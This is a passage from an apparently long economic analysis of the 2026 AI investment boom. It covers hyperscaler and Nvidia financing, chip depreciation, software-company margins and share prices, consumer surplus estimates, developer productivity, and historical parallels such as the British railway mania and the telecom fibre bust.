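The spending immediately reduces the hyperscalers' cash. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, writes that it is denting their profits and "demolishing" their cash flows. Oracle is the most exposed of them. Rogelberg reports that Oracle ended its 2026 fiscal year with a negative cash flow of $23.7 billion, nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of commitments to lease AI facilities that had not yet opened. Much of this is for one customer, OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle.

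Revenue has been growing too. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) told investors that its hyperscale customers' sales growth was accelerating and their margins were expanding as new chips came into use. Cloud companies also have large backlogs of contracts for services they have not yet delivered. But some of these contracts are with model providers that still need outside money. OpenAI's contract with Oracle and Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $576 billion.

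### How long a chip earns money

A hyperscaler's profit depends heavily on how many years it expects its chips to last. If it expects them to last longer, it records less depreciation each year, even though it paid the same cash for them.

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips and rents them out. After electricity, staff and buildings, it keeps 60 percent of the rent, which is its operating margin before depreciation. It wants its $100 billion back plus 10 percent a year on whatever it has not yet recovered. If the chips earn the same amount every year for *n* years and are then worthless, the cash needed each year is:

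- $100 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ)

| | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Cash needed per year | $23.0 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Revenue needed per year | $38.3 billion | $67.0 billion |
| Operating profit after depreciation | $6.3 billion | $6.9 billion |

Halving the life of the chips raises the revenue needed by 75 percent. Shareholders face a larger danger if a company expects its chips to last six years and they last only three. It would collect $23 billion and report a profit of $6.3 billion each year. At the end of the third year, the chips would still be on its books at $50 billion, which it would have to write off. Its total loss over the three years would be $31 billion.

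Old chips usually keep working, but their owners have to lower the rent as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If the cash from the chips fell by 25 percent a year over six years, they would need to bring in $38.9 billion in the first year to earn the same 10 percent, almost as much as chips that lasted only three years. Nvidia's yearly releases make some decline likely. But chip rents rose in 2026, and older chips have probably earned more so far than their owners planned. Rents could fall quickly once there are enough new chips.

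Depreciation also affects the combined profits of the AI industry. When a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips from Nvidia, Nvidia records all of it as revenue, and at its current margin about $67 billion becomes operating profit. The hyperscaler spreads the cost over six years, so it records only $16.7 billion in the first full year. Together they report about $50 billion more profit than they would have without the sale, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. Damodaran finds that the building boom has raised the total earnings of American companies in this way and supported share prices.

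The effect reverses if orders stop, because the hyperscaler still records $16.7 billion of depreciation every year while Nvidia records no new sale to offset it.

### Slok's argument about where the money comes from

A chip maker's profit is good evidence that companies are buying chips, but much weaker evidence that AI users are paying enough to cover the cost of those chips. This is because the buyers can also pay with loans, investors' money or income from an unrelated business.

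Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in August 2026 that much of it does come from investors. He divided AI companies into four groups and compared their operating margins. Rogelberg reports that silicon and equipment companies had a margin of 41 percent, while companies making models and applications had a margin of −59 percent. The second group was spending $1.59 for every dollar it received from customers, and some of that spending became the first group's profit. Slok concluded that the boom's profits were "funded by investors rather than earned from customers." If investors stopped covering the losses, chip makers could lose sales even while AI use kept growing. (Apollo is itself one of the firms working with Nvidia to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.)

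Damodaran estimates that revenue from AI products and services is running at about $250 billion a year, while Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at $430 billion. That revenue could not cover Nvidia's sales even if all of it went to Nvidia. The investment could still be worthwhile, because chips earn revenue for several years. Spread over five years, one year's purchases of $430 billion would cost $86 billion a year. But if purchases continued at the same rate for five years, the yearly cost would rise to $430 billion, and customers would eventually have to spend much more to cover it.

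Slok's explanation fits some buyers better than others. OpenAI's purchases depend on new capital, while Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Slightly more than half of Nvidia's sales go to hyperscalers, most of which earn large profits from advertising, shopping or ordinary cloud services. Those profits are the hyperscalers' own money, but they are little evidence of what customers will pay for AI.

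But hyperscalers are no longer Nvidia's main source of growth. Sales to its other data-centre customers, which include AI clouds, businesses and governments, rose by 195 percent in the year to October and accounted for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase in data-centre revenue. Some of these customers are financially weak. Nvidia says many AI clouds and model makers are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support," and it has helped them.

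### How Nvidia's support returns as sales

Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs. Critics call such deals circular financing, because the money can come back as orders for chips. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a model provider. The provider spends the money renting computers from a cloud company, which uses $6 billion of it to buy Nvidia chips. Nvidia records $6 billion of revenue and, at a 75 percent margin, $4.5 billion of gross profit. It doesn't record the $10 billion as a cost, because it exchanged cash for shares.

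Nvidia has paid out $11.5 billion in total, including $1.5 billion to make the chips, and received $6 billion. It profits only if the shares are worth more than $5.5 billion. The sale may have been sensible for both sides, but the $6 billion of revenue doesn't show whether anyone outside the deal wants the provider's product.

Rising share prices can also add to reported profit. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year. Without those gains and some smaller adjustments, its net income would have been $99.5 billion instead of $118 billion.

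Nvidia's largest arrangement is a guarantee for the planned site in Ohio. SB Energy is developing the site, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of obligations for the land, power and buildings if OpenAI does not pay. In return, the site will use only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, and each new generation of chips should bring Nvidia at least $150 billion in revenue. The guarantee takes effect in stages, with the first expected in the fiscal year ending in January 2029. It shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

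If OpenAI keeps paying, Nvidia makes the sales and the guarantee costs it nothing. At a gross margin of 72.5 percent, one generation of chips would earn Nvidia about $109 billion in gross profit, slightly more than the most it could owe. That profit doesn't fully protect Nvidia, though, because the guarantee covers the site and not the chips. If OpenAI ran short of money after the buildings were ready but before the site was full of chips, Nvidia could owe rent on space for which it had sold few chips.

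Investors reacted to the risk. When reports in July suggested a guarantee of up to $250 billion, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose from 0.40 to 0.82 percent of the amount insured. The investor who gave Gerut these figures also linked the news to a $250 billion fall in Nvidia's market value.

Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, by promising to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the banks that lend the money to build it. If other customers rent more than the minimum, Nvidia takes a share of the extra revenue. Colette Kress, its finance chief, says the company therefore gets "paid twice." If the customers don't come, Nvidia has to pay rent on chips it sold. In July it listed $36 billion of commitments under its agreements with AI clouds.

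*With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026) describes reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, questioned how the company chose the startups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees. American regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting, but the focus of the investigation is unclear, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School told Estrada that financial support for chip buyers makes it harder to know how much they would buy without it.

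### The case that the demand is real

Kress rejects the charge of circular financing. She expects AI labs to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's sales in its next fiscal year, which would be about $175 billion at the growth rate Nvidia forecast in August. Nvidia has announced investments in the labs worth less than a third of that. Even if the labs spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, they would still need other sources for most of the money for one year's purchases. This is a strong answer to the claim that Nvidia is simply buying its own products, but it answers Slok less well because other investors may supply the rest.

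Customer revenue is more direct evidence against Slok's argument. Anthropic's revenue now far exceeds its computing bill, which it did not at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and other providers improved in the same way, the industry would need less outside capital to make the same purchases. The hyperscalers' faster growth is also evidence against Slok's argument, but some of that growth comes from renting computers to those same providers.

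Nvidia's supporters also point out that the chips are in use and customers want more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that demand was growing much faster than 70 percent and that a lack of supply was limiting the forecast. Nvidia raised its forecast to about 75 percent in November. Kress argues that the labs' reliance on Nvidia's support is a limited risk because other customers could take the chips if one lab bought less than planned.

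Full data centres are good evidence against one kind of bubble, in which companies build capacity that nobody uses. The evidence would be stronger if all the users paid prices that covered the cost. An AI company can fill a data centre by serving free users and training models, and pay the rent with money from its latest funding round. If one lab cuts back while computing is scarce, another customer can take over its chips at a good price, but the price would be much lower if several labs cut back together.

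### Borrowing spreads the risk

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their investment from profits, but they are now borrowing more. The five largest issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, about four times their yearly average over the previous five years, according to a Bank of America analysis cited by Rogelberg.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, noted in its June 2026 annual report that AI investment was outpacing the companies' earnings and free cash flow. According to Rogelberg, the bank warned that disappointing returns could make lenders and investors pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a long slump in investment. If hyperscalers slowed their spending, many borrowers across the supply chain could struggle to replace the lost revenue and repay their debts.

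Debt changes who bears the loss when chips earn back less than they cost. If a hyperscaler spends $100 billion of its own cash on chips and recovers only $69 billion, as in the depreciation example, its shareholders lose $31 billion. If a neocloud borrowed $80 billion of the $100 billion, the $69 billion it recovered would not repay the loans, even before interest. Its lenders would then lose money too, and so might any supplier that had guaranteed the loans.

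### One hyperscaler in four roles

A large cloud company can earn money from a model provider even when the provider earns very little. Amazon and Google each invest in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity, resell its models and compete with it.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on a provider's model through a hyperscaler's marketplace. The hyperscaler keeps $16 as a fee. The provider pays it another $48 to rent computers and spends $30 on staff and other costs, which leaves a profit of $6. The hyperscaler earns a 30 percent margin on the rent and owns a tenth of the provider.

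| Hyperscaler's role | What it receives | Its profit |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | $16 fee | $16.00, before selling costs |
| Landlord | $48 rent | $14.40 |
| Investor | a tenth of the provider's $6 profit | $0.60 |
| Total | | $31.00 |

The hyperscaler makes about five times as much from the sale as the provider does. If the customer switches to the hyperscaler's own model at $80, the computing costs the hyperscaler only $33.60, because it pays no rental margin. It keeps $46.40 but has to pay for training the model. A hyperscaler that designs its own chips can also avoid part of Nvidia's margin.

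These roles can offset one another when model prices fall. Suppose competition halves the price of the provider's model and customers use twice as much of it. The provider's revenue stays the same but it needs more computing, so the hyperscaler's stake in the provider may lose value. However, the hyperscaler may also rent out up to twice as much computing capacity. Hyperscalers therefore depend less than model providers on the price of a token, as long as customers keep paying for that capacity.

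The same connections can make a hyperscaler's growth look more independent than it is. If a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in a model provider and the provider spends the money on the hyperscaler's computers, the hyperscaler reports $10 billion of cloud revenue that it funded itself. Frost and colleagues find that the large American AI companies took part in nearly 70 percent of deals involving AI model companies in the latest years they studied, so such overlap is common.

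The hyperscaler's roles also stop offsetting one another if the provider runs out of money. The hyperscaler would then lose the rent and the marketplace fees, its shares in the provider could become worthless, and it would need new tenants for the data centres it had built for the provider. Some customers might move to the hyperscaler's own model, but at the prices in the example, it would need about two of them to replace the profit from three customers who had used the provider's model.

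## Testing software firms and measuring what users keep

A software company might sell law firms an application that uses an AI model to check contracts. AI gives the company a new product but also adds a cost, because the company pays the model provider whenever a customer uses the application. The same models help newcomers, and even customers, write competing software. Whether the company gains depends on how it charges and on what it owns that others can't easily replace.

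### A $30 seat with $9 of model usage

Suppose a software company charges $30 a month per seat and has a gross margin of 80 percent, so its direct costs are $6 and its gross profit is $24. It then adds an AI assistant, and the average user's model usage costs the company $9 a month. Under flat pricing, the company keeps the price at $30 and absorbs the cost. Under usage pricing, it bills for the assistant separately, in this case at cost plus 50 percent, or $13.50.

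| Per seat, per month | Before AI | Flat pricing | Usage pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 | $30 | $43.50 |
| Ordinary direct costs | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Model usage | – | $9 | $9 |
| Gross profit | $24 | $15 | $28.50 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 50% | 66% |

The gross margin falls in both cases, but under usage pricing the company earns more per seat than before. To get back to an 80 percent margin, it would have to charge $45 for the $9 of usage, and at that price many customers would rather buy tokens directly from the model provider.

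The gap widens if people use the assistant more. If usage doubles, costing the software company $18 a seat, gross profit per seat falls to $6 under flat pricing and rises to $33 under usage pricing. Usage pricing also helps the company if AI lets the customer employ fewer people. Suppose a customer cuts its seats from 100 to 80 but its total AI use still costs the software company $900 a month. The company's monthly gross profit from that customer, which was $2,400 before AI, drops to $1,020 under flat pricing but only to $2,370 under usage pricing.

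Flat pricing benefits more when models get cheaper. If the cost of usage falls from $9 to $4.50, the flat-price seller keeps the whole saving and its profit rises to $19.50. The usage-price seller applies its 50 percent markup to a smaller bill, so its profit falls to $26.25 unless customers use the assistant more.

Actual margins have fallen, as in the example. BSIC, a student investment club at Bocconi University, reports that software companies accustomed to gross margins of 85 percent are adjusting to 60 to 70 percent as they add AI features. It says young companies built around AI average about 25 percent, and that their margins sometimes turn negative when usage surges.

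### The fall in software shares

Investors worried more about rivals than about token bills. On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released 11 plugins that adapted its Claude Cowork assistant to particular kinds of office work. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* reports that within a week, a widely held fund of American software shares was 32 percent below its September 2025 peak and the sector had lost about $2 trillion of market value. The title uses a trader's nickname for the sell-off, based on "software as a service." Thomson Reuters shares fell nearly 11 percent in early trading after Anthropic released a tool for in-house lawyers, Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* reports. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, traced the selling to fears about Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools.

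Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, found that many leading software companies had lost 20 to 40 percent of their value even though most had reported growing revenue and met or beaten earnings forecasts. Investors were paying less for each dollar of current earnings because they had become less sure the earnings would last.

Much of the fear then faded. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a software fund rose 41 percent from April to October 13, short of the 47 percent needed to make up a 32 percent loss. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes the recovery to a sharp rise in expected earnings. In late November, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), an Arabic translation of a Financial Times article, reported that software shares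 had performed about as well as chip shares since the start of the year.

During the sell-off, investors also marked down hyperscalers for fear that their AI investments would earn too little. AI could fail to repay its investors and still destroy the software industry, though Dubach argues that it can't do both. This could happen if cheap coding tools let many companies copy a software product while competition kept the price of the tools close to cost. Software companies and AI investors would then both do badly, and the people who use software would get most of the benefit.

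### ServiceNow's AI sales and its share price

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage IT help desks, staff requests and other internal work. In January it forecast stronger sales than analysts expected, but Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reports that the forecast did little to calm investors. ServiceNow's shares fell after both the January and April results.

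In October, ServiceNow reported quarterly revenue of $4.11 billion, up 20.5 percent from a year earlier, and its AI results looked strong. Net new AI contract value grew 65 percent and the renewal rate was 98 percent, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. ServiceNow began the year with a target of $1 billion in AI contracts and raised it to $1.5 billion in May and $1.7 billion in October. The day after the results, its shares fell 27 percent, from about $150 to $109.67, according to AiSeek's *ServiceNow shares fell 26.95% after Q3 report; Pomerantz opened investor investigation* (2026).

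In *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, written while the shares were still falling, Moadel (2026) gives most weight to ServiceNow's forecast that growth in contracted revenue due over the following 12 months would slow from 21 to 18.5 percent. Its finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, said some customers had renewed early, which moved their contracts out of the fourth quarter. She also said ServiceNow was temporarily recording extra help with large AI projects as professional services instead of subscriptions.

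ServiceNow's adjusted earnings were $1.00 a share, 2 cents less than analysts expected. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* attributes the shortfall to lower interest income and the cost of borrowing to buy Armis, a security company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reports that acquisition costs also cut the operating margin from 17 to 9.5 percent. Neither explanation involves the cost of AI models, so ServiceNow's results are weak evidence that token bills are ruining software companies.

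The slowdown would make the contracted revenue only about 2 percent smaller than at the old growth rate. But the share price fell from more than 37 times annualized third-quarter adjusted earnings to about 27 times, so most of the fall reflected lower expectations for later years.

The $1.7 billion AI target was too small to outweigh those doubts. It is about a tenth of ServiceNow's annual revenue at the current pace. Some AI sales may also replace ordinary ones. If a customer moves from a $100,000 contract to a $120,000 package that includes AI, a company could count up to $120,000 of AI sales while its revenue rises by $20,000. Investors in a software company therefore need to know how fast its total revenue, profit and AI sales are each growing.

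### Whether applications will keep the profit

William Blair, an investment firm, expects companies that build AI into everyday applications to be well placed as models become more alike. BSIC explains why software companies might keep the profit. An AI agent needs only a good model to draft an answer, but to approve a purchase or change a customer's record it also needs permission, the right data and a log of what it did. The records and permissions that ServiceNow and Salesforce already hold for thousands of large organisations are what Teece calls scarce complementary assets.

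Established companies can also sell AI to their existing customers. Salesforce got more than 60 percent of a recent quarter's bookings for its agents and related data products from existing customers. In the Fortune commentary *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, Henriques (2026) calls the sell-off a "misguided panic" and names Salesforce, Booking and IBM as companies that are thriving with AI.

Software companies can also switch models. If the company in the seat example moves two-thirds of its $9 of usage to open-weight models that cost an eighth as much, its usage bill falls to $3.75, and its gross margin under flat pricing recovers from 50 to 67.5 percent. The investment firm Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the software companies Notion and Shopify already use open models adapted to their own work. At OpenEvidence, a medical information service, such models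 cut the cost of processing text by 44 percent.

Model providers are the most obvious threat to this position because they can sell applications themselves. If the $9 of usage costs the provider only $4 to serve, the provider can offer the same $30 seat and earn $20, while the software company earns $15. The provider could even cut the price to $25 and still earn $15. But it would have to win the customer's trust and connect to the customer's records, which is easier for a tool that drafts contracts than for one that runs payroll.

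Software companies are also entering each other's markets. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, says that customers are replacing their older sales and customer-service systems with ServiceNow's. If he is right, ServiceNow's gain comes out of other software companies' revenue.

Customers can also build their own tools. A business with 2,000 seats at $30 a month pays $720,000 a year, the cost of four developers at $180,000 each. If AI lets four developers write and maintain a good substitute, the business can demand a discount without building one. ServiceNow's 98 percent renewal rate suggests that few customers have left so far, but it doesn't measure how many got a lower price by threatening to leave. Long contracts can also delay departures.

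### What people would accept to give up AI

Software companies and model providers are paid for only part of the benefit that AI produces. Economists estimate how much consumers keep by asking how much money people would accept to go without AI, because many people use chatbots for free and prices alone can't measure the benefit to them. People with paid subscriptions should account for the fee they would save, so their answers measure consumer surplus rather than the total benefit.

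Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American AI users in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They estimated a demand curve from the share of users who refused each amount, and took the area under the curve up to $500 as the average monthly value per user. They then multiplied that average by the number of users and by 12 to get an annual total.

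| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a later survey raised the annual estimate to $183 billion in July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. They compared this with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

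Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the March surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025 and conclude that users keep most of the gains, as Nordhaus found for earlier innovations. The revenue figure comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025. AI companies' sales have grown several-fold since then, so the comparison probably overstates users' current share, though much of the growth came from businesses.

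The main objection to the surplus estimate is that the choice was hypothetical. People may refuse $100 in a survey but accept it when the money is real. They also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend the question as the right one for measuring the welfare of people who already have AI, but a company's revenue depends on what people will pay.

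The total also depends heavily on the roughly 12 percent of respondents who refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user had the median value, the annual surplus would be about $16 billion, close to revenue rather than far above it. An average is the right basis for a total, but these respondents may have been exaggerating or may not have taken the offer seriously.

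Other errors could make the estimate too low. The calculation values AI at $500 for everyone who refused that amount, though some of them would probably hold out for much more. Going without AI for a year might be worse than 12 separate months without it. People may also forget the AI inside search engines and other products. But the respondents came from an online panel and may be keener on technology than other AI users, which could make the estimate too high. Nearly half used AI for work, so some of the surplus may reflect benefits that their employers pay for.

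The survey behind the $183 billion figure asked about giving up every AI tool at once, so the figure may overstate what providers could eventually collect through subscriptions or advertising. A ChatGPT user who could switch to Gemini for free would pay very little to keep ChatGPT, however much they valued having a chatbot. Respondents used an average of 2.6 AI products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in the value reported by users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

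### Whether AI spending pays for businesses

Businesses provide much of the industry's revenue and can compare what they spend on AI with what they get from it, though the result depends on which output they count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

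Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and software releases by only 30 percent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang favour the explanation that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort, so writing code faster mostly moves the delay to the next stage. They also found that more new apps appeared in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

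Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month and uses $1,500 of AI tools. If the developer makes 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases, the cost per commit falls by 61 percent and the cost per release by 15 percent. If the AI bill reached $4,500, a release would cost as much as it did without AI. This assumes that the extra releases are as valuable as the old ones, which the app marketplaces give some reason to doubt.

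The results also matter to the business that pays $720,000 a year for software. Suppose building a substitute used to take eight developers. If each produced 180 percent more, it would take three, and building would be cheaper than buying. If each produced 30 percent more, it would still take about six. The study doesn't settle whether building is cheaper, because it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may need less review. AI tools have also improved since the study appeared in May.

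Some companies have decided their AI bills were too high. Activant Capital reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI coding budget by April, then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool. Bills had been $500 to $2,000 per engineer, so the cap mainly affects the heaviest users. An engineer who reached the cap on three tools would spend the $4,500 a month in the example. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal Claude Code licences, citing token costs, and moved thousands of employees to its own GitHub Copilot. One unnamed company ran up a $500 million Claude bill in a month after failing to set usage limits.

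These cases suggest that some of the growth in usage came from employees who had no reason to economise. Meta employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to an internal leaderboard that rewarded token use whether or not the work was useful. Such usage is likely to shrink first when companies start to check what it achieves. But the cases don't prove that AI spending returns less than it costs, because a company that caps its spending may be cutting only the least useful tenth of its usage.

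There are early signs that AI is raising productivity across the economy. Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had found that gains in individual studies did not yet appear in national statistics. In a March 2026 update, Imas wrote that revised national data had begun to show them, but warned that this was not the final word.

### How competition passes savings on

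Even when AI saves a business money, the business may not keep the savings. Suppose law firms charge clients $500 for a contract review that costs them $450 in staff time. An AI tool saves $100 of that time and costs $10, so the cost of a review falls to $360. The first firm to adopt it can earn $140 a review instead of $50, or lower its price and take clients from other firms.

Once every firm has the tool, they undercut one another until the price reaches about $410 and each earns $50 a review again. The clients then keep the whole $90. A survey of the law firms would show no increase in profit per review, and readers might wrongly conclude that the AI was useless.

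The firms still can't stop using AI, because without it a review would cost them $450 and now sells for only $410. A firm would pay up to $100 for the tool, and the $10 price depends on how many model providers and software companies compete to sell it. AI companies can therefore keep earning revenue from customers whose profits have not risen.

Law firms with few competitors, or with a reputation that clients will pay extra for, would keep more of the $90. Lower prices could also attract clients who used to sign contracts without a review, raising the firms' total profit and their use of AI. If neither happens, a firm that has passed its savings on to clients has no extra profit to pay for a growing AI bill, so it has a strong reason to cap its AI budget or look for a cheaper model.

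## What investors earned from earlier fast-growing technologies

Companies that supplied earlier technologies often passed most of their gains on to customers, as the law firms did in the contract-review example, but a few kept large profits for decades. Both kinds of case help in judging how long an AI company's profit might last.

### British railways in the 1840s

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission before it could force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The national government's whole budget was about £50 million.

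The first three rows below come from Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, and the last two follow from them.

| British railways | 1845 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles open | 2,536 | 6,621 |
| Construction cost per mile | £35,000 | £35,200 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,470 | £2,080 |
| Total yearly revenue | £8.8 million | £13.8 million |
| Revenue as a share of construction cost | 9.9% | 5.9% |

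Customers spent 56 percent more on railways in 1850 than in 1845, but the companies had built 161 percent more track. Each extra mile brought in about £1,200 a year. Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000 a mile each year. Most cost 50 to 100 percent more, and Odlyzko estimates that they earned £1,000 to £1,500. Before paying for coal and staff, investors had expected £10 of yearly revenue for every £100 they put in, and they got between £2.50 and £5.

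Railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Construction continued long after the fall began, because companies could earn a little from a line only by finishing it. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, turned out to have falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders, but Odlyzko argues that high costs and low revenues caused most of investors' losses.

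Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used lists of subscribers to new railways. Merchants provided 30.7 percent of the capital, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, provided 1.2 percent. People who subscribed before a company's shares reached the stock market made the largest gains. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) suggests that investors forecast dividends well in the short term but failed to foresee the longer-term fall.

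Passengers and businesses could still use the national railway network, and Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the British economy as a whole gained. In 1855 The Economist called the railways an honour to the country but "great failures" commercially.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed, but a few years later many of the lines proved successful. Odlyzko argues that this experience misled investors in the 1840s, who expected the next, much larger set of lines to do as well.

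### American fibre networks around 2000

US internet traffic roughly doubled every year in the late 1990s, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, spoke of it doubling every 100 days. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by eight and the second by about 2,000. Telecom companies spent more than $100 billion laying fibre-optic cable across the country because they expected explosive growth, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and describes the market forecasts of the time as highly inaccurate.

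New equipment made the oversupply worse by sending many colours of light down one optical fibre, which let carriers multiply the capacity of cables they had already buried. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed.

Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* puts average use of the networks at about 3 percent of capacity, compared with about 15 percent in the late 1980s. The 3 percent figure exaggerates the glut, because carriers keep perhaps 40 percent of a network in reserve and data traffic may peak at 20 times its average. The fall from 15 percent is harder to explain this way. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that the excess came from swaps and leases, not from building too many physical networks. These deals let many companies sell capacity on the same cables and undercut one another without digging new trenches.

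Telecom companies owed $650 billion by the time the bust was under way, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and their shareholders lost everything. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, for $250 million.

Bargain buyers like that one gained from the bust, as did internet users and the companies that served them. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how Google and Facebook later earned large profits from advertising. However, Communications of the ACM reports that much of the fibre laid in the 1990s has never carried data, even though companies are now laying more.

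### Airlines

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Yet Ritter (2005) observes in *Economic growth and equity returns* that the owners of airlines "have not gotten rich." The economist Severin Borenstein calculated in 2011 that American airlines had lost nearly $60 billion on domestic flights since 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes.

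An airline earns nothing from a seat that is empty when the plane leaves. Suppose a flight has 150 seats and costs $20,000 to operate, plus $20 for each passenger. After selling 100 seats at $220, the airline has just covered its costs. It gains by selling the other 50 at any price above $20, and rivals on the route with empty seats have the same incentive. If they all cut fares to fill their planes, the passengers who would have paid $220 also pay less. A model provider with idle chips has the same reason to cut its prices.

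Airlines can also move planes to any route that becomes profitable, so high fares attract competitors. Borenstein attributes much of the loss to weak demand after the attacks of September 2001 and to competition from low-cost airlines, whose costs stayed well below older airlines' costs even as the difference in fares shrank. Passengers gained most, because fares fell substantially after adjusting for inflation. A company with unusually low costs can still do very well in an industry that does badly. Southwest, one of the low-cost airlines, returned about 26 percent a year to shareholders between 1972 and 2002.

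### Microsoft and Intel in personal computers

IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Both suppliers were free to sell to other manufacturers, and dozens of companies soon made compatible machines. Competition among them pushed computer prices down, which helped Microsoft and Intel because almost every cheap computer contained their products. IBM sold its personal computer business to Lenovo in 2005.

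Customers could easily switch computer brands, but their programs ran only on Microsoft's operating system. Developers wrote for that system because it had the most users, and users chose it because it had the most programs. Microsoft's yearly revenue grew from $1.2 billion in 1990 to $23 billion in 2000, when almost half of it was operating profit. Intel, which competed directly with AMD's compatible processors, relied more on better factories and larger volume. It still earned $10.5 billion after tax on revenue of $33.7 billion in 2000.

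Controlling a standard also attracted regulators. An American court ruled in 2000 that Microsoft had broken competition law to protect its monopoly.

Investors who bought Microsoft shares in its 1986 initial public offering made a fortune. At the end of 1999, the shares cost more than 60 times the company's yearly earnings, and they did not return to that price until October 2016. Revenue nearly quadrupled over that period, so buyers in 1999 who expected the business to grow were right, but they earned only dividends for almost 17 years. In 2020, Intel's shares were still well below their 2000 peak.

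### Cloud computing after 2006

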